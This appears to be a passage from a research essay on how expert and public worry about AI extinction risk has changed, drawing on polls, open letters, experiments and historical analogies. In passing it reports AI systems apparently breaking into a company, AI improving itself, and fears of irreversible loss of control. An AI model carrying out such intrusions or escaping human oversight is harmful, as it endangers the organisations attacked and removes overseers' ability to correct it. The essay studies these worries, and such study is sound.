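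Experts may also have come to want slower development, though the evidence is patchy. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster than the current pace while 34% chose slower. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers on 1–9 October 2026 in which almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed. With so small a sample, the margin of error is over nine points, so this result is compatible with no change since 2024. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers probably became more cautious after the summer of 2026, but these polls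 differed in both their respondents and their questions.

Like the public, most researchers don't see extinction as their main concern about AI. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, and fewer than half were seriously concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions an open-ended question to more than 4,000 researchers, 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern.

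People who follow AI closely have also misjudged how the public would react to it. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a group of forecasters who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. These forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* They may have assumed that other people would be as alarmed by the same advances as they were.

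### Experts who changed their minds

Surveys can't show whether individuals change their minds if the respondents change, so it helps to follow a few people over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" that range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that the people listed define doom differently, and some give no deadline.

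Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of AI risk show why the time frame matters. In December 2024, a month after reports that AI progress had hit a wall, he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years. He had previously said 10%, and he attributed the change to AI advancing much faster than he had expected. In September 2026, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he thought a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, was not unreasonable. The probability was no higher, but the period was a third as long, so he had become more alarmed. If the risk is equal every year, the first estimate implies 0.35% to 0.74% a year and the second about 1.05%.

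Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, is a similar case. His entry in the 2025 list was already very high, at 46%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, and newly places it in the very near term.

Forecasters move their dates later when progress is slower than they expected. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the scenario's final stage between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%. Although progress was slower than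 predicted, Kokotajlo was still saying in September that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

None of the best-known alarmed experts seems to have become much less worried because progress appeared to slow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in September 2025, about six weeks after GPT-5 came out. That was the top of the 10% to 25% range in the 2025 list. Even Gary Marcus, who called GPT-5 overhyped, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He thinks unreliable AI is dangerous too, so slower progress gives him no reason to worry less.

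Less famous researchers may have become calmer without announcing it. Someone who has publicly warned of extinction would also be embarrassed to withdraw the warning after one weak product launch. It would be more informative to study how people with little reputation at stake respond to new arguments, but there is hardly any evidence. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience before and after a talk about extinction in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of ten people who considered themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate of the risk and two lowered it, while newcomers often raised theirs. Ten people are too few to prove much, but settled opinions would help explain why experts' estimates move so little.

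### Open letters and warnings

In five public statements, experts said what had prompted them to speak. The first was a direct reaction to GPT-4. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter asking companies to pause training of anything more powerful for six months. The letter said that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks and that companies were in a race nobody could control.

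The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, named no model or incident. The organizers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Many signatories probably held these views before GPT-4 and now felt able to state them. Many warnings can therefore follow a jump in perceived AI progress even when few experts have changed their minds. This would fit AI Impacts' survey that October, in which the median risk estimate was unchanged.

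The third statement came in October 2025, during a lull in perceived AI progress and eleven weeks after the weak launch of GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, signed the statement. The organizers pointed to the companies' declared aim of building superintelligence within about ten years. The GPT-5 launch had not changed that aim, so it gave the signatories little reason to withhold their support.

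Employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. As the title implies, they were worried about the speed of AI development. That month's break-in at Hugging Face probably did not prompt the letter, because OpenAI admitted its role only on 21 July, which left at most ten days to write the letter and collect signatures.

September's warnings began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him predicting that there would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoed the employees' letter. One reason he gave was that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. The break-ins made these warnings easier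 to believe, but Coxon and Amodei were mostly warning about future AI.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several risk estimates, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, recorded with 22 current and former employees of AI companies. It had released 12 of them. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders are alarmed, but they can't be used to estimate how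 many.

The five statements suggest that experts react to where they think AI is heading. Three of them appeared soon after an apparent jump in capabilities or in a year of rapid progress, and referred to it directly or indirectly. None of the five was based mainly on harm already done. New capabilities seem to affect when experts speak up, but experts also spoke up during a lull, because companies were still trying to build the systems the experts feared.

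### Whether AI companies gain from alarm

Sceptics suspect that company leaders exaggerate the danger. Telling investors that a product is powerful enough to end humanity is good advertising, and strict rules are easier for a rich company to follow than for a new competitor. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports the fear that talk of doomsday will lead to rules favouring the largest firms, and LeCun's view that centralized control of AI is more dangerous than an AI takeover. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

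However, commercial interest can't explain most expert concern. The typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey was a published researcher with no large company to promote, yet half of the 2024 sample put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. Hinton and Coxon had both given up jobs at AI companies. These people could have other motives, such as wanting their field to seem important, but they don't profit from rules that protect Anthropic or OpenAI.

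People also suspect AI experts of self-interest when the experts are optimistic. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports that 73% of experts in a Pew survey expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and jokes that people who work on AI would say that. If the same interest can explain both optimism and alarm, it isn't a very useful explanation of either. LeCun also had an interest, since strict licensing would have hurt Meta, which was giving its models away while he worked there.

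A better version of the objection is that Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown when Anthropic was ahead. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together, so his call was convenient for Anthropic as well as cautious. Irving made a related criticism, although he is more worried than Amodei. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and could stop on their own. Anthropic did delay its next model on its own in November and lost time against its competitors, which is some evidence that the concern was sincere.

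## Studies of what changes people's worry

Experiments can test one influence on worry at a time, whereas polls can't separate the effects of everything that happened in 2023. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group something different, and then ask everyone the same questions. Since the groups are otherwise alike on average, a difference in their answers too large to be luck must come from what they saw.

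### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

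The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale from 1 to 10, which the third study also used, the effect was 0.31 points. That is proportionally about half as large, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how many hypotheses they were testing. (They had registered 69 in advance. Even if all 69 had been false, three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% test.)

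An effect of 0.25 points could be visible in a poll. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, it would raise the share of people above the original median from 50% to about 58%. However, participants gave their ratings in the same session, so we don't know whether the effect lasted a week. They also rated what AI might do, and someone can raise that estimate without feeling more worried.

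The extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause everyday harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and, less certainly, by 0.12 in the third. This resembles YouGov's finding that worries about deepfakes, dependence and human contact rose together in spring 2025. Alarming news seems to make people think somewhat worse of AI in general, whatever the news is about. *Study Report*, by Travis M., gives another reason to think so. Among 403 Americans who rated 16 worries about AI in October 2025, people who were more worried about one tended to be more worried about the others, and a single common factor accounted for about half the variation.

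That survey also contained an experiment, whose result doesn't necessarily contradict Hoes and Gilardi. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance. Travis M. concludes that more information doesn't meaningfully increase concern. But with about 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of perhaps 0.9, the experiment could only distinguish an effect from chance if it was above about 0.18. Both groups also read about all 16 dangers, so the experiment tested only the effect of the extra detail.

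Neither experiment can explain the rise in unease in 2023, because both were run later. By then the participants, including those in the control group, had lived through a year or more of real headlines about AI and extinction. The experiments therefore measure the effect of seeing a few more.

### Political statements about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether political arguments change what people want done about AI and automation. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects. The rest read no statement, and all the changes below are relative to this control group.

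| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

The effect on mentions of job losses probably overstates the change in worry. The researchers asked people to write arguments for or against intervention and used a language model to classify the answers. People who had just read three paragraphs about disappearing jobs could repeat that argument. The effect on demand for intervention is a better measure of worry, because people had to take a position.

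On both measures, the pessimistic statement had a much larger effect than the optimistic one. If this holds in public debate generally, reassurance during a lull would undo only part of the effect of earlier warnings. But both statements combined claims about the economy with policy promises, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of good or bad news.

The statements also brought participants' views closer together. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic statement had more effect on those who started out negative. By contrast, American liberals and conservatives had grown further apart in their worry about extinction by September 2026. The results may differ because the politician in the experiment was fictitious. Participants could judge the argument without knowing which side it came from, which is rarely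 possible when Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump is speaking.

A statement that changes people's opinions may not lead them to act. Almost 43% of the participants said they intended to sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about three points, and the pessimistic one evidently didn't greatly increase signatures.

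### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

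The average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Most people didn't change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it, a split very unlikely to be due to chance. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

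| How much they had heard about AI risk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result suggests that arguments change the views of people who haven't heard them before. That would also help explain why opinion moved so much in 2023 and so little afterwards, when most people had heard some version of the argument. But the organizers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who found the talk surprising may have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand, which would produce the same pattern.

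This audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll with the same wording. People who attend an evening talk with that title are presumably more willing than most to take its argument seriously.

The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed if the same people had spent the hour listening to a sceptic, or had simply thought about the question twice. Some may have felt that they ought to be more worried after hearing the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been the least impressed. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered at the start would be about four points instead of six. Soares was both the speaker and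 a co-author of the study. There was no later survey to show whether the change lasted until April.

Trippenbach and colleagues say arguments about extinction usually fail to mobilize people because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The Harvard newcomers' reaction is consistent with this, since raising an estimate in a lecture hall is much easier than joining a campaign. If people underestimate exponential growth, even those who follow the news may expect too little progress from AI, and a real acceleration could leave their worries unchanged.

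### The reasons people give

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans why they agreed or disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In the discussion of *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024), Moss recalls that people who agreed mentioned technology experts' concern, films such as *The Terminator*, and things they had noticed about AI itself, for instance that it seemed to be learning faster than people could handle. Many others just said the threat was serious.

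The first reason fits the cue account and the last fits the perceived-progress account, but we can't tell which was more common because Rethink Priorities analysed only the reasons for disagreeing. The question may also have favoured answers that fit the cue account, because the statement was famous mainly for its signatories and could easily bring experts to mind.

Films are a poor explanation for changes in worry. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, long before worry rose. It may still have made the warnings of 2023 more effective by helping people picture what the experts were talking about.

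Rethink Priorities originally planned to repeat its survey every month, partly to see how people reacted to new models, but a change in funding reduced it to once a quarter. Its surveys found somewhat more worry in 2024 than in 2023 and almost no further increase by early 2025. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, but predicted that it would respond to "publicly legible developments" or a major event. That prediction is reasonable and would explain why the public ignored advances that only specialists could see, but the surveys were too far apart to test it.

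### Users and non-users

If seeing AI improve makes people worry, those who use it most should worry most. YouGov's April 2023 poll found this pattern, with concern about extinction 26 points higher among frequent users than among people who never used AI.

Age is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose that 40% of frequent users were under 30 and 10% were 65 or over, while 12% of people who never used AI were under 30 and 30% were 65 or over. Age would then account for about seven of the 26 points, given how much each age group worried.

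Some of the remaining gap may come from people who had no opinion. When YouGov asked about pausing AI development, frequent AI users were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure, and more likely to oppose a pause. If people who had never tried AI were more often unsure about extinction, fewer of them would count as concerned, even if they were no less worried. An interest in technology could also lead some people both to try chatbots and to read warnings about them.

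By June 2025 the comparison seemed to point the other way. YouGov found that weekly users were more positive than others about AI's effects on society. That finding concerns general unease, not extinction, so both findings could be true of the same people. But it is no better as evidence of how using AI changes people's views, because people who like AI use it more and people who try it and dislike it stop. Worry may also reduce use directly. In September 2026 some Britons told Opinium that warnings had made them cut back, though this relies on their own accounts.

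Knowing about AI doesn't seem to have a consistent effect either. Travis M. found almost no relationship between self-rated knowledge and concern, although only ten participants called themselves experts and just one claimed to know nothing. A better test would be to give a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves' concern a few months later. Following the same people as they started using AI would also help, though they would still have chosen when to start.

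### Tests of progress itself

The extinction headlines, the pessimistic statement and the Harvard talk all changed what people heard about AI while the technology stayed the same. People's estimates of the danger or their demand for action rose, which gives the cue account more experimental support than its rivals. But none of these studies varied who was speaking, so they are better evidence that alarming messages matter than that people follow the leaders they trust. The statements about job losses made people more likely to want intervention, which also gives the jobs account some support.

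There is much less experimental evidence about perceived progress. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restricting technology, for example by taxing automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Support for a policy isn't the same as worry, and a video of a machine doing your job shows a threat to your income as well as progress in AI. Showing people an ability unrelated to their work, such as proving a theorem, would separate the effect of perceived progress from the effect of that threat.

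Another approach is to tell people how soon powerful AI will arrive. For UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts increased worry about job losses, but shorter timelines generally didn't increase it more than longer ones. Similarly, *Trend across time*, an earlier study by the research organization GovAI, found that people's views on whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminated didn't differ significantly between time frames of 10, 20 and 50 years.

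The 2060 group is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing slower progress. If worry depended on how soon people expected powerful AI, those who read 2060 should have been less worried than those who read 2026. Yet UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed more believable. When they ran the survey, in March 2024, 2026 was less than two years away. (The same press release describes people given shorter timelines as "slightly more anxious", but the article's abstract reports no general increase.)

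This result is only weak evidence against the perceived-progress account. The forecasts did not meaningfully change people's expectations of when job losses would happen, so the experiment can't show what would happen to their worry if they changed their minds about how fast AI is advancing. The experiment could also have missed small effects. With about 610 people in each group, two groups would have to differ by about 0.11 standard deviations for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

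Giving people a distant date is also different from telling them that progress has slowed. People who read "2060" still learned that experts expected AI to take their jobs, which could alarm anyone who had thought it never would. Someone who reads that a new model has disappointed its users learns instead that earlier predictions were too bold. None of these experiments gave people that kind of news, or news of an AI system breaking into a company, so they don't show how lulls or incidents affect worry.

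Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost by showing one group reports that AI scaling had hit a wall and another group an unrelated article. They would first need to check that the reports changed how fast people thought AI was advancing. If 45% of the second group were worried about extinction, about 1,500 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points. The total of 3,000 people would match the size of Hoes and Gilardi's first study. The researchers would also need to question the same people again some weeks later, because a fall that had disappeared by then would be weak evidence of how the public would react to a year-long stall in AI progress.

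## Earlier quiet periods, for AI and for other dangers

No experiment can show people a stall that lasts for years, and the lulls of 2024 and 2025 ended within months. Longer quiet periods in the past are the closest substitute, though each differs from an AI stall in some important way. AI fell short of expectations in the late 1980s. Interest in nuclear weapons faded after 1963 while the weapons became more destructive, and Americans worried less about climate change after 2007 while the planet kept warming.

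### The AI winter

In 1987 the market for specialized AI computers collapsed. Many companies also found that expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations. Investment shrank, and researchers call the following years an AI winter. This period is the best historical example of an AI stall because both the industry and the press accepted that progress had fallen short.

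*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined how *The New York Times* covered AI between 1986 and 2016. The researchers took over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million articles. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. The researchers also calculated what share of the newspaper's articles discussed AI each year.

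The newspaper's coverage of AI fell at the start of the AI winter and reached its lowest point in 1995. The share of AI articles complaining about a lack of progress peaked in 1988. The newspaper therefore reported the disappointment almost at once, and attention stayed low for years. This supports the perceived-progress account, at least for attention. The tone changed much less, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years.

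It is harder to tell what happened to the fear of losing control of AI. By the 2010s, the share of AI articles mentioning this fear was more than three times what it was in the 1980s. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average, and there must have been fewer than that during the slump. That is too few to tell whether the fear faded along with the coverage. Some of the mentions are also mistakes, because the researchers counted a concern whenever any one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

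Coverage did not rise steeply again until late 2009. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess became one of the subjects the newspaper linked most closely with AI, but no comparable boom followed. Fast and Horvitz consider the cause of the 2009 rise unclear. They mention the revival of neural networks, but the image-recognition contest result that convinced most of the field about neural networks came only in 2012, when coverage had been growing for about three years. They also mention a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had discussed the long-term risks of AI. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he isn't a neutral judge of its importance.

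The AI winter is good evidence that the press loses interest in AI when the technology disappoints. But the AI of 1987 hardly affected most people's lives, and no pollster regularly asked whether they feared it, so the winter provides almost no evidence about what happens to fear that is already widespread.

### Nuclear weapons after 1963

In 1961 Gallup asked Americans whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected their outlook or plans, and 30% described a general dread. Two years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The issue then faded quickly, according to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984). Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded when only 25 came to its convention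 in the spring of 1964.

The weapons did not become less dangerous. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. American engineers also developed missiles that could each carry several warheads aimed at different targets.

Historians often cite two poll figures to illustrate the fall in concern. Boyer writes that 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, and 16% did in 1965. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* gives the same percentages, but dates the second to 1964 and credits both to Gallup.

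The two figures probably come from different questions. Boyer's footnote cites two books for them, a collection of Gallup polls and *Hopes and Fears of the American People*, and people asked about their fears for the country will naturally mention war more often than people asked to name its main problem. The Gallup results in Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, give another reason for doubt. In November 1962, just after the Soviet Union had agreed to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, 21% of answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem concerned the Cold War or the threat of war in general, and 3% concerned war with Russia. If the crisis produced only 24%, a reading of 64% on the same question in 1959 is hard to believe. (Another 31% named Cuba, and many of those people presumably had nuclear war in mind, so 24% is a minimum.)

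Other figures from Gallup's question still show a large loss of attention. Foreign affairs made up 72% of answers in November 1962 and 20% in June 1964. They were back at 57% in August 1965, but by then the United States was fighting in Vietnam. Boyer reports that when a 1969 poll let people name two or three problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

Expectations of war followed a different course. Smith also lists Gallup's results on whether people thought a world war was likely within five years.

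| Gallup poll | Situation | Expected a world war within five years |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | Korean War | 76% |
| August 1959 | A month before the Soviet leader's visit to America | 19% |
| September 1961 | Berlin crisis | 53% |
| April 1963 | Five months after the Cuban missile crisis | 24% |
| June 1965 | Escalation in Vietnam | 34% |

These figures are strong evidence that fear of war did not follow the power of the weapons. Both superpowers developed hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles in the 1950s, yet the share expecting a world war fell by 57 points between 1951 and 1959. That share rose when relations between the two governments worsened and fell when they improved.

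Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, tested this relationship using 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963 and a daily score of how hostile or conciliatory each side had been, based on the front page of *The New York Times*. More people expect a war within 25 years than within two, and the length of time in the question explained 70% of the variation between polls. Adding the news scores and a few other variables raised this to 90%. Hostile news raised the expectation of war and conciliatory news lowered it. Mueller tried many equations, which makes a close fit easier to find, but the direction of the effects is consistent with Smith's table.

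The share of people expecting war had fallen to 24% by April 1963, three months before the governments agreed on the test ban treaty, and it was ten points higher at the next reading. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis explains the fall better than the treaty, which is often credited with ending the fear. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities as the crisis was ending, and 45% thought it had made war with Russia less likely, while 28% thought it had made war more likely. Frightening incidents can evidently leave people less afraid if they end well.

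The treaty better explains the loss of attention. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the new mood by January 1964, more than a year before the main escalation in Vietnam. The treaty had also solved part of the problem by ending most tests in the atmosphere, which had put radioactive strontium into wheat and milk. Parents who had joined the movement because of fallout had good reason to relax, even though the danger of war remained.

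Boyer gives several other reasons for the apathy. Nuclear strategy had become a subject for specialists, and the theory of deterrence suggested that large arsenals would prevent a war. Publicity about nuclear power gave the atom a more cheerful image. Underground tests gave people nothing to see. AI systems that companies do not release may be just as easy to ignore.

The Vietnam War caused the rest of the decline. In July 1966 the board of SANE, the main American disarmament group, put nuclear issues ninth on an agenda that was mostly about the war, and in 1969 it dropped the word "Nuclear" from its full name. Some activists had changed focus sooner. A student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin abandoned the issue in the autumn of 1963 to organize a rally about Vietnam, so the treaty may not fully explain even the early decline.

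Many Americans still expected a world war during these quiet years. In 1976, when hardly anyone was campaigning about nuclear weapons, 43% thought the United States would fight in one within ten years. We know little about what people expected between 1963 and 1976, because pollsters almost stopped asking. A fall in attention can therefore make it hard to tell whether people are still worried, and the same could happen with AI if pollsters lost interest in it.

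Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in four decades, while public interest had risen and fallen. The conclusion about beliefs is too strong for expectations of war in the near future, which varied between 19% and 76% in the 1950s alone, but more convincing for what people thought a nuclear war would be like. Most people imagined total destruction, seldom thought about it and did nothing to prevent it, much like the voters in 2026 who expected AI to cause extinction but ranked other issues higher.

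The movement revived in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the revival to contamination from nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and the return of Cold War hostility, none of which was an advance in weapons.

The nuclear case is clearly an imperfect model for an AI stall, because nuclear technology kept improving and people relaxed only because its owners seemed less likely to use it. An AI stall would be closer to the reverse, since progress would slow without a treaty or any change in the companies' intentions.

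### The fall in climate concern

American worry about climate change had fallen steeply by 2010, as the Gallup figures quoted at the start show, and it reached a low of 25% in 2011, though nothing had happened to reduce the danger. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming also fell, from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009.

Most of the decline Pew measured happened before several events that are often blamed for it. In November 2009 hackers released emails that critics said showed climate scientists manipulating data. News coverage peaked around the Copenhagen climate summit that December and fell in 2010. Washington had record snow in February 2010. All of these may have deepened the decline, but Pew had already measured a 14-point drop.

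The recession and the political parties are more serious candidates. Scruggs and Benegal (2012) argue that the recession caused the decline, because concern fell as unemployment rose and also fell in Europe, where American politicians have little influence. On this view, people facing unemployment are less willing to believe in a problem that is expensive to solve. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017) surveyed the same Americans in 2008 and 2011 and found little sign that economic hardship had changed their views. They consider political cues a more plausible cause. However, comparing individuals can't rule out that the recession affected everyone's views, since people with secure jobs saw the same bad economic news.

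The timing fits the political explanation. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a limit on carbon emissions, but only eight House Republicans voted for one in June 2009. Yet the drop Pew measured was largest among independents, at 22 points, compared with 14 among Republicans and eight among Democrats. Party loyalty alone is unlikely to explain that order, so the recession probably contributed too.

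Later data fit the economic explanation less well. Scruggs and Benegal expected belief to recover once the job market did. By March 2015 unemployment had fallen to about 5.5%, but only 32% of Americans told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming. In 2020 the pandemic caused the sharpest rise in unemployment since the Great Depression, yet the share barely changed, from 46% that March to 43% a year later. Government payments protected many incomes in 2020, so the two recessions aren't fully comparable. Still, a recession doesn't seem to be enough to reduce worry about climate change without cues from politicians, consistent with Brulle and colleagues' finding that elite cues and the economy both mattered.

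The climate case is more like a change in what leaders say about AI than a stall in AI progress. It is relevant mainly because it shows that a large, politically contested worry can shrink by a third within three years even when the danger has not decreased.

### Downs's cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, offered a general explanation of why Americans lose interest in domestic problems they haven't solved. His cycle has five stages:

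1. Before the public notices, a problem exists and may already be severe, but only experts and interest groups pay attention to it.
2. Dramatic events then alarm the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines, as some people become discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject, and the rest get bored. Usually another problem is entering the second stage by then.
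5. Afterwards the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm continue to operate.

Downs thought a problem goes through this cycle only when most people aren't suffering much from it, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is no longer exciting. Extinction risk from AI meets the first condition, since it hasn't hurt anyone yet, and the second, since many people like using AI. A lull in progress would mostly affect the third, because new models and strange incidents keep the subject exciting.

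Public concern about nuclear weapons fits Downs's fourth stage well but not his third. The public relaxed because a treaty seemed to have begun solving the problem, rather than because they had learned what solving it would require. The theory is also hard to refute, because Downs gives no length for any stage and almost any rise and fall in attention can be made to fit. For example, worry about global warming rose from 25% in 2011 to 45% in 2017, higher than before it fell, and Downs could call that one of the occasional revivals his theory allows.

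### The finite pool of worry

Concern may also fade because people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. This idea, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, is called the "finite pool of worry". The Vietnam War's effect on the disarmament movement looks like an example, as does the recession's apparent effect on climate concern.

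COVID-19 was an unusually good test of the theory, because it gave almost everyone a new and serious worry at the same time. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020. Concern about climate change hardly fell, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

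Attention seems to be limited. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) found that people posted less about climate change on Twitter when COVID-19 cases and deaths were rising, and Sisco and colleagues also found that attention to the pandemic displaced attention to the climate. The Illinois interviews from 1962 gave a similar result. During the Cuban crisis, 65% of respondents had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week, more than double the share that spring, while fewer than in the spring had thought about money, health and other personal matters.

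A new crisis would therefore probably push AI out of the news without making people think it was safe. But the pandemic was short, and people had held their views on climate change for years, whereas newer worries might be easier to displace.

### Attention, worry and laws

The cases suggest that attention falls faster than stated worry when a danger goes quiet.

| Period | The danger itself | Attention | Stated worry |
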